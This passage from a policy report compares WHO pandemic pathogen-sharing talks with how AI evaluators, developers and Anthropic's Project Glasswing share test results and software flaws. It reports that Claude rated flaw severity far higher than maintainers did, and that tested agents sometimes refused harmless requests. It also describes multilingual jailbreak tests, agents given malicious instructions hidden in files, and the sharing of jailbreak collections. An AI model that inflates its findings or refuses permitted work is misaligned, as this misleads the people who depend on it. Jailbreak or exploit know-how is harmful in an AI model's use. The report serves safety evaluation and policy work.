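Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The dispute over pathogens therefore delays every other part of the agreement, including its commitments on drug regulation, supply chains and local vaccine production.

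The arrangement does protect countries that supply pathogens. Article 12 requires all parts of the new system to start at the same time, so governments cannot begin sharing viruses and leave the vaccines for later, as Indonesia feared they would in 2007. Because the treaty cannot go ahead until the annex is agreed, poorer countries will also know what they will get before they accept any duty to share.

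### From the missed deadline to the target of May 2027

A working group of WHO member states has been negotiating the annex since July 2025. Its last session before the deadline ended on 1 May 2026, when WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time. Later that month the Assembly gave them another year. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) attributed the failure to agree largely to developed countries' reluctance to accept a binding contract at the time of access. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan wrote for Third World Network, which campaigns for the developing countries' position, but the disagreement they describe has dominated the talks since.

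In July, the European Union and the Africa Group, which negotiates for the WHO's African members, each presented a design for the whole system. The WHO's staff offered a third, which attracted little interest.

At the September session, negotiators turned to what a country should do when it discovers a dangerous pathogen. According to Third World Network, they largely agreed that the country would assess the risk, notify the WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated bodies, and attach a permanent tracking code to both. They did not agree on whether these steps would be legally required. Many countries, most of them developed, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. Others objected that scientists might find a new virus in a remote animal population where it posed no immediate threat to people.

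Negotiators also disagreed about which pathogens to cover. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines or medicines during such an emergency. One developing-country delegate said that governments like theirs could not accept a duty to share pathogens unless they received benefits at that stage. A narrower list would make the exchange more even but leave more outbreaks without agreed rules.

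The ninth and latest session ran from 2 to 13 November. Its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, but members did not reach agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members plan further rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027. The WHO is due to elect a new leader that month, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the campaign to affect the talks.

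### The federated and hybrid models

The two designs are more alike than the argument over them suggests. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, notes that both would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where material is stored and when a user takes on obligations.

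| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Move between laboratories under a standard contract, which the recipient accepts before shipment | Move through the WHO-coordinated network under a shipping agreement |
| Sequences | Stay in a national, regional or other recognised database, where users analyse them | Go to recognised databases, some of which allow anonymous access |
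| Registration | Every user registers | Users register if the providing country requires it |
| When a benefit-sharing contract binds | Before a manufacturer gets access | Before access, after access or not at all, as the providing country chooses |
| When benefits fall due | The 20 per cent share starts automatically in a declared emergency | Signatories have duties in both kinds of emergency; other users' duties depend on who they are |
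| Sharing outside the system | Sequences go only to recognised databases | Countries may make separate deals |

*The Federated Model* (2026) describes a system in which a vaccine company that wanted to study a new coronavirus would register once with a central catalogue run by the WHO. The catalogue would describe the virus and point to the database holding its sequence, but would not contain the sequence itself. The company would send its analysis to run on that database and would get back results such as a family tree of related viruses. It could not download the raw sequence, even in an emergency. It would also sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10 per cent of its production and sell another 10 per cent at cost, a stricter term than Article 12's "affordable prices".

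The proposal overstates its case in arguing that mass copying would become "structurally impossible rather than merely prohibited". A laboratory with a physical sample can sequence the virus itself, and only its contract would stop it from passing the sequence on. The outputs the proposal would allow can also reveal the data. An alignment, for example, sets genetic sequences side by side, so it may contain the sequence that is supposed to be withheld.

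Blocking such results would hinder vaccine makers, who need to know the sequence of a viral gene to build a vaccine from it. Third World Network describes a more flexible version of the model in which the providing country could permit downloads. This would let vaccine makers work normally, but copies would exist outside the database.

The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) lets the providing country choose among three levels of access, which it compares to traffic lights:

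- **Green:** the user accepts basic terms, such as safety rules, but has no duty to share benefits.
- **Orange:** the user gets access after promising to sign a benefit-sharing contract.
- **Red:** the user must sign the contract first.

The EU argues that nobody would have to share openly, and that its model should be compared with today's fragmented arrangements, not with "an idealized system" that companies might refuse to join. A country that wanted a guaranteed return could insist on red, but this may not help much in practice, because if a neighbouring country shares a similar virus on green, a manufacturer can use that one and ignore the stricter terms. Third World Network points out that, for the orange route, the proposal sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for a user who never signs.

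Critics also argue that the green route is unlawful under Article 12. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot oblige governments to share while letting users choose whether to join. Article 12 supports this by placing access and benefits "on an equal footing", but it also refers to "participating" manufacturers, which implies that some will not participate. The text does not clearly require everyone who receives a sequence to sign a contract, although a system that few companies joined would hardly put benefits on an equal footing with access.

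### Why anonymous access is the hardest point

A laboratory that ships a virus sample knows where it is going, but a public database such as GenBank lets anyone download a genetic sequence without registering. *Open access or open extraction*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, points out that nobody can then tell whether a health agency or a drug company took the sequence. Under the hybrid model, users would accept terms with a click, but if the database were anonymous, the WHO would not know who had clicked. If a company later sold a vaccine, the WHO would have to show that the company had used that copy of the sequence and not an identical one from elsewhere.

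Anonymous access also weakens a company's reason to sign. Suppose Alder would normally sell its pandemic vaccine at $10 a dose. Donating 20 million doses would cost it $200 million in lost sales, and selling another 20 million at half price would cost $100 million. If Alder thinks such a pandemic has a one-in-ten chance of happening during the contract, signing costs it $30 million on average. It might accept that if the contract were its only way to get new pathogens quickly, but it has little to gain from signing if it can download the sequences anonymously.

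Article 12 leaves the problem unresolved, because it tells negotiators to address both "traceability measures and open access to data". Requiring users to register is a possible compromise. GISAID, the database that received the first Omicron sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept terms. Third World Network reports that Germany has repeatedly described GISAID as open access. It also reports that the managers of Pathoplexus, a newer database, told negotiators that registration did not necessarily conflict with their values. Scientists still shared the Omicron sequences quickly under GISAID's rules, so registration need not cause a damaging delay.

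But registration identifies only the people who use that database. A registered user could pass on a copy, and another country could publish a sequence of the same virus from its own patients. At the November session, Pakistan acknowledged the view that manufacturers may get sequences anyway, but replied that "availability somewhere" was not the same as lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This fairly describes what developing countries want, but it gives a company that already has the sequence no reason to sign.

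### Contracts at the time of access

Developing countries want users to accept binding terms before receiving any material, because a provider loses most of its leverage once it has handed the material over. In December 2025, a group of more than 80 of them presented draft standard contracts. At the Assembly in May 2026, the African countries argued that waiting until companies had developed and patented their products was "procrastination". Namibia objected to wording that would make access a firm duty while leaving benefits as "options". Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity, an alliance of developing countries from several regions, said in November that no country wanted to depend on "charity" in the next pandemic.

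Their distrust comes partly from experience. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2026) cites Inmazeb, an Ebola treatment that the US company Regeneron developed using a sequence from a patient in Guinea in 2014. Regeneron received substantial public money for the drug, but Guinea received no share. Caribbean countries told the July session that they were at the back of the queue for COVID-19 vaccines because they had little purchasing power, even though pathogens and sequences had been shared promptly. They concluded that voluntary measures would not help them.

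Opponents of stricter access rules fear that they will slow the response to an outbreak and make research harder. The drug industry's international association is IFPMA, whose *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) warned that a shift away from open access could undermine science and innovation. The companies IFPMA represents would also have to donate the vaccines, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. But some supporters of benefit-sharing have the same concern. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for affordable medicines, wants researchers to be able to combine pathogen data with other data across many databases and tools.

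The Africa Group says its system could answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes, citing a European network that operates across 22 countries. Even if that is right, under the proposal the conference of all the treaty's members would have to approve faster authorisation in an emergency, which might take much longer. Databases in poorer countries would also need staff and equipment, and a researcher comparing viruses from 40 countries would depend on all 40 systems working together.

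The case for signing contracts in advance is stronger. Large manufacturers could sign years before an outbreak, as flu vaccine makers have done under the PIP Framework, so contracts would not delay them when one began. A small company or university that had not signed could accept standard terms without negotiating. Requiring contracts at the time of access therefore need not cause much delay. A ban on downloads would disrupt research far more, and governments could require contracts without a ban.

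Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that advocates stronger pandemic rules, favours a hybrid system because scientists already use many platforms, some open and some restricted. She says it would need enforceable benefit-sharing and permanent identifiers (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). Those conditions would remove much of what developing countries dislike about the EU's proposal.

KEI's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes separating benefits from access altogether, so that the duty to share benefits arises when a company registers or sells a product. Governments would require any manufacturer seeking to sell a pandemic vaccine to show that it had a binding agreement with the WHO. The rule would apply wherever the company had found the sequence, so scientists could share data freely.

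In the Alder example, the company would now lose its customers in every country that applied the rule if it refused to sign. The plan would fail if the largest markets stayed out. A government desperate for vaccine might also waive the requirement in an emergency. Countries that discover pathogens would have to trust richer governments to enforce the rule against their own suppliers, after giving up the power to withhold samples.

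### American health deals outside the WHO

The United States is outside the WHO and has been making its own health agreements. It has made more than 30 since December 2025, worth $20 billion in total, according to a count by You, Gao and Xu (2026) in *World Insights*. These agreements mainly fund work on diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, but Zimbabwe says the United States also asked it for biological material.

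Zimbabwe left talks with the United States in February 2026 and called the terms "asymmetrical". A government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said Zimbabwe would have had to share biological resources and data over an extended period, with no guarantee of access to vaccines or treatments developed from them. He said the United States had offered no epidemiological data of its own. This account comes from a report by You and colleagues for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look exploitative. The report is good evidence of Zimbabwe's complaint, but not of what the United States asked other countries to provide.

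Cullinan (2026) noted in September, in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, that the terms of many deals are secret. The better-documented disputes concern health records. Ghana rejected an agreement that would have required it to share 25 years of its citizens' records, according to You and colleagues. Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) reported in *Digital Colonialism* that Uganda agreed to allow access to patient data in December 2025, when it stood to lose more than a billion dollars in aid. Zambia shelved its deal in May 2026 after Washington tied it to an agreement on minerals, but signed a five-year health agreement on 8 October, according to a US government statement in allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026).

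If a deal does include samples, the country receives money for clinics now, whereas the 20 per cent share of vaccine under the PABS annex would arrive only in a pandemic. That could be a reasonable choice for a government whose HIV programme is about to run out of money. But the government would be selling access to viruses nobody has discovered yet, at a price set by its present need for aid. The deal would also weaken the position of countries still bargaining in Geneva, because American companies could get similar viruses without signing a contract with the WHO.

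## How national AI institutes and developers share findings now

The nearest equivalent to the WHO influenza network for AI findings is a group of ten institutes and government offices that test AI models together. The group has publicly shared only testing methods and results on models that were already available. Britain and the United States have tested an unreleased model together, outside the group. Six large developers also exchange safety information under an agreement that does not yet include governments.

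### The evaluator network

The network's founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. China and India are not members, and Kenya is the only member from Africa. The members promised to share research, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", according to Thurnherr, so each government decides what to pass on.

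At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change as a move towards rigorous, comparable ways of measuring AI and away from a narrower focus on "institutional safety frameworks".

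The members agree on much about evaluation methods. In February 2026, the British institute (UK AISI) listed the points of consensus in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*: evaluators should state the purpose of a test, explain it well enough for others to repeat, and report how uncertain the result is. The members had not settled what to share when sharing details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

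They completed their first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), make results comparable, improve elicitation, and run and record tests. An inexperienced institute could use this advice to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, but it would still need access to the model.

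### The three joint tests

| Published | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Institutes got different scores from the same model |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English |
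| July 2025 | Unnamed models, one of them closed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | The two models tested on fraud and leaks passed 46 and 23 per cent of tasks on average |

The first test showed how hard it is to interpret another institute's score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that three teams gave the same model the same maths problems. Singapore's team recorded 89.9 per cent correct, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

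On the reading test, the American team recorded a score of 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The gaps, of up to nine points, came entirely from differences in elicitation and not from any team's mistake. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions.

For the second test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent, but does not identify which was which. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. The two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. Automated marks differed from human reviewers' marks in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Native speakers could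 therefore catch failures that automated marking missed.

Britain also ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one public and the other an internal French set of 13,000 prompts. The French set is the clearest published example of test material that a member shared but outsiders could not get. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to take the results as evidence of whether any model was unsafe or fit for release.

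The third test examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, all with simulated tools. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, and others included a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent had to read. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to complete it, so a model with a 23 per cent pass rate did not necessarily do harm in the other 77 per cent.

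In the hacking part of this test, the evaluators gave two open models ten attempts at each task. On the easier of two benchmarks, one model succeeded in only some of its attempts on 49 per cent of tasks, and the other did so on 57 per cent. An institute that tried each task only once could therefore easily miss an ability. Doubling the amount of text the agent could process made almost no difference, which is useful for an evaluator with a small budget to know.

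None of the published reports describes testing an unreleased model or sharing a secret finding. The first two tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download. This made sense for comparing methods, because every institute could get the same model without asking its developer. The third test used a closed model whose developer had already described its language abilities, which suggests that the model was on sale.

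*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint test in the published record up to October 2026. The members may exchange sensitive results in private, and outsiders might not know. But a government planning its defences cannot rely on an exchange that nobody has promised.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three tests. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two but led neither. Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs.

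Kenya's contribution grew over time. In the second test, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In the third, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform with scoring rules it supplied. The automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice marking errors.

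Kenya's role somewhat resembles Indonesia's in the flu network before 2007, when Indonesia supplied viruses that foreign laboratories analysed. But Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, and Canada, a rich country, had a similar role to Kenya's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether either country wanted to run models. They recommend that each participant lead part of a test, get direct access to the models and keep the right to use the tools it helped build. These terms would enable Kenya to repeat a test after the joint exercise ended, but would not entitle it to another country's findings.

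### Britain, the United States and the unreleased o1

The British and American institutes were testing OpenAI's o1, then unreleased, around the time the network published its first results on Llama. NIST reports that the institutes had access for a limited period, ran separate but complementary tests, and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release on 5 December 2024. The institutes also published an overview and a technical report.

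This arrangement gave the developer a chance to fix problems before release, which would have benefited users everywhere. It also let two governments see the evidence while it could still affect the release. Other governments could read the public report, but they had no comparable role in the test.

In one smaller partnership, Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents could complete 12 routine tasks without leaking data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data. This finding is useful to businesses but much less sensitive than evidence that a new model can take over a power company's network.

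### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr offers a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the network. Her starting point is those two countries' own interests. Sharing can spread common standards, build trust and let other institutes contribute research. For any item that offers such benefits, she asks two questions:

1. Could it include sensitive or proprietary information?
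2. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the item with the network by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
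| Decide case by case | Detailed methods, including elicitation; early research; forecasts; test results shared after a model's release |
| Share only with trusted partners, if at all | Test results shared before release; access to unreleased models; model weights; reports of break-ins at AI companies |

The same test result can therefore move from the most restricted tier to the middle one when a company releases the model. Thurnherr's reason is that a leak before release could help the company's competitors or a rival state, and could damage the institute's relationship with the company. She thinks these dangers are smaller after release, although a detailed report could still upset the developer.

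These reasons are partly about commercial and national advantage, and only partly about public safety. Britain and the United States understandably want to protect their lead, but another government has no reason to accept that as grounds for leaving its own hospitals or power stations unprepared.

Thurnherr's categories are also broad. A one-sentence warning about an unreleased model falls into the same category as a full report on how evaluators tested it, although an attacker would learn far more from the report. She recognises this and recommends narrower categories. She also warns that too little duplication between institutes could leave everyone relying on the same methods. The maths test supports this concern, because the teams discovered their differences only by repeating one another's work.

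### Selective disclosure and the biological tiers

In ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute proposes instead that evaluators start by being as open as possible, then practise "selective disclosure", which means withholding particular details when there is a good reason. It gives reasons to withhold three kinds of material: datasets about weapons or cyberattacks, which could help someone carry out an attack; descriptions of successful jailbreaks, which could serve as instructions; and even harmless test questions, which can lose their value after publication because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

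This last risk is a reason to keep questions off the public internet, but a weak reason to withhold them from another institute that can store them securely. The Canadian institute suggests that members of the evaluator network could keep private test sets for this purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious in its tiers for biological tests, and would release information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. Its public tier includes the field of biology, the expertise of any human participants, the study's limitations and full results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks could also see a fully specified threat model, which describes how someone might use AI to cause a particular harm. The Forum would keep most of these threat models private if the harm could be very large. Its most restricted tier covers private test data, data used to make a model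 better at biology, and specific weaknesses.

The three schemes treat similar material differently:

| Material | Thurnherr | Canadian institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General testing methods | Network, by default | Public | Public |
| Elicitation methods | Case by case | Public unless they would help an attacker | Trusted networks |
| Working jailbreaks | No separate category | Developers and trusted bodies, such as network members | Those who need the details to act, at least until a fix or a set period |
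| Results before a model's release | Trusted partners only, if at all | No special rule | No special rule |

Who receives a sensitive finding depends on who counts as trusted. The Canadian institute says that evaluators could securely send jailbreak methods to government institutions such as the network's members, which include Kenya. Thurnherr thinks the network is currently the wrong place for the most sensitive information and prefers sharing it with individual allies. The Forum mentions "relevant government agencies" without specifying whose, so an evaluator could follow its advice by informing the US government alone or all ten network members.

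### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers have gone further than the governments in one respect, because they have a signed agreement on sharing. All the Forum's member firms joined it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
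- **Threats**, such as evidence about people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, the Forum's term for dangerous abilities.

A firm may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. These include strengthening its safeguards, improving its tests, looking for misuse, preparing for incidents, repairing weaknesses in its own systems and creating training examples to close a known safety gap. It may not use the information simply to make a more capable product. The Forum says it has built legal and technical protections for intellectual property and made sure the exchange complies with competition law.

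That limit on use matters because a developer can keep a finding secret and still benefit from it. If OpenAI told Anthropic how an evaluator had brought out a dangerous ability, Anthropic would need the details to test its own models, but the same details might help it build a better model. Under the agreement, Anthropic could use them only for testing. OpenAI would still have difficulty detecting a breach, because engineers cannot unlearn a technique.

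Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged briefings for rival firms on OpenAI's misuse reports and on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published or planned to publish. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's progress report from February 2026, says that members have since shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

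The progress report also says that firms shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but it describes no dangerous-capability findings, and its specific examples mostly concern safeguards. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, which is plausible, but it has a stake in the agreement's success and gives no figures. The Forum plans to invite other leading developers and to explore ways of sharing information with governments.

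### Why near-equals find it easier to share

The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange requires trust because of its "reciprocal character". Its published descriptions contain no rule that a firm must share one jailbreak for each one it receives. This resembles the looser, diffuse reciprocity that Keohane described. The six firms can rely on it because they all build advanced models, face similar attackers and expect to discover things the others need.

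A less equal partner might struggle to join. Suppose each of the six firms discovers ten useful jailbreaks a year, and each jailbreak is worth 1 unit to every other firm. Suppose also that admitting another member does 3 units of harm to each existing firm, through the added risk of leaks and the loss of some commercial advantage.

| New member | Value it gives each firm | Net effect on each firm | Value it receives |
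|---|---|---|---|
| A seventh developer that contributes ten jailbreaks | 10 | +7 | 60 |
| A national institute that contributes one | 1 | −2 | 60 |
| The same institute, which also contributes language tests worth 4 to each firm | 5 | +2 | 60 |

In the second case, the six firms together lose 12 while the institute gains 60. Admitting the institute would do more good than harm, but the firms would have no selfish reason to agree. Someone would have to pay them, require them to share or find something else the institute could offer.

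A country could realistically offer language expertise in return for access, since the network's tests revealed weaknesses that English tests would have missed. Kenya's fraud tasks are another possible contribution. But a developer could hire Kiswahili speakers or commission its own tasks, so these contributions may not secure much access. A country with the only samples of a new virus has more leverage, as Indonesia did with its newest H5N1 strains.

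Limits on use are also easier to enforce between companies than against governments. All six firms are American-owned, and one could try to enforce a contract against another in court. A government that received a jailbreak could promise to use it only for defence and then pass it to an intelligence agency, and the firm that supplied it would probably never find out. Equal bargaining power would not solve this problem, and a weaker state might be more trustworthy than a powerful one with a large hacking programme.

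### The case for earlier warnings

The main objection to tiers like Thurnherr's is that they give most countries testing methods but no warnings. Suppose the British and American institutes discover that Heron can attack power grids eight weeks before its release. They could immediately warn electricity companies at home. Kenya would have the network's testing software and guidance but might not learn the result until Heron went on sale, or later if officials took time to decide. If Kenyan companies used the same faulty control software, they would have lost eight weeks to repair it. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026 created a real inequality of this kind.

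Defenders of the tiers reply that wider sharing could leave everyone worse off. As with the bird flu papers, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help an attacker or a competitor. Thurnherr adds that developers might then withhold information from the British and American institutes, unless the law compels them to share it. Without that information, the institutes could no longer warn anyone, including their own governments.

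This is a good argument for restricting elicitation methods, jailbreaks and access to unreleased models. It is also partly persuasive for countries outside the arrangement, because they benefit when an institute's private report leads a developer to improve its safeguards. But better safeguards on Heron would not repair the faults in Kenya's control software, and a country that never receives warnings loses little if other governments stop sharing them with each other.

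The argument is weaker against a short warning that leaves out the method. The Frontier Model Forum would already tell trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness, provided the notice does not reveal the model or the technique. An institute could similarly tell its partners that AI attacks on power networks had become more likely and advise them to bring forward repairs. There are few leading developers, so recipients might guess which one was involved, and the notice could attract attackers. But operators could start repairs without knowing how the evaluators had made Heron succeed.

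Developers could agree to such notices before testing begins, which would make a warning less likely to damage their trust in an institute. Thurnherr expects this trust to matter less if institutes gain more power to demand information. While access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to let an institute test its next model.

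## Claude Mythos and the unequal sharing of software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to the model, without putting it on sale, so that they could repair important software before other developers built similar models. Users everywhere can install the repairs, but only the chosen organisations, most of them American, could use the model to examine their own systems.

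### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The people who maintain these three programs had repaired the flaws described here before Anthropic published the details.

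Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), cited evidence from outside the company. The British AI institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence against him is incomplete, because the British test measured skill at attacking networks and Mozilla compared Mythos only with an older model from the same company. If he is right, organisations outside the project lost less than they feared, since they could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

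Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. The eleven companies and foundations that joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, are all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

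### From discovery to repair

Anthropic handles the flaws it finds through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, so that a fake site looked genuine. A flaw in open-source software like this normally goes through five steps:

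1. **Discovery.** The model reports a possible flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate.
2. **Checking.** One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this step for some findings, including when maintainers ask for unchecked ones.
3. **Notice to the maintainer.** The maintainer gets the report in private, with a suggested repair where possible.
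4. **Patch.** The maintainer writes a repair and releases it. In May, this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.
5. **Public notice.** The maintainer may publish an advisory, and Anthropic later releases the technical details.

Maintainers have 90 days to act on any flaw Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, they will have 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.

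Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 1 February 2027 and the maintainer releases a patch on 15 February. Everyone can install the patch that day, and Anthropic will generally withhold the full technical details until 17 March to give users time to do so. If no patch appears, Anthropic aims to go public on 3 March, whereas the old limit would have given the maintainer until 2 May. The new deadline leaves less time for an attacker to discover the flaw independently. But some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with each project. If a maintainer still misses the deadline, attackers and defenders may receive a description of the unpatched flaw on the same day.

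Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to do this. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or important.

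### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

Anthropic's public totals for open-source software show a wide gap between finding flaws and fixing them.

| 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals, which cover 680 projects and include flaws found by other Claude models. By November, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 per cent in May. Anthropic knew of no patch for the other 4,458. An attacker would learn a great deal from a list of these, although some may be false alarms.

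Human checking is the main bottleneck. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 per cent as real, but more than 30,000 remained unreviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check. It also acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still unreported because nobody has had time to report them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in August, while its detailed ledger counted only 202. (The August figure for reported flaws in the table is also based on the ledger.) Garrity also found that Claude tended to exaggerate the severity of flaws. Among those rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. In November, Anthropic lowered some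 of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. These errors make the exact numbers unreliable, but by either count maintainers have patched only a small fraction of the flaws the models found.

The totals for private code are larger and harder to check. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds between April and July, and that the open-source work had produced another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical. Anthropic based these figures on a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true effect is at least five times greater. It has not said how many of the flaws its partners found remain unfixed. Companies can probably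 fix their own code faster than volunteers, because they have paid staff and don't need to coordinate with outsiders.

So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the published flaws. Garrity, cited by The Hacker News, counted only 2 exploited flaws among 300 credited to Anthropic or the project. The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

### A repair reaches everyone, but access does not

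A hypothetical bank in Nairobi runs its servers on Linux, protects its connections with wolfSSL and uses a payment system written by its own staff. When maintainers repair Linux or wolfSSL, the bank gets the patch free, on the same day as JPMorganChase. Public health also benefits, since one of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data.

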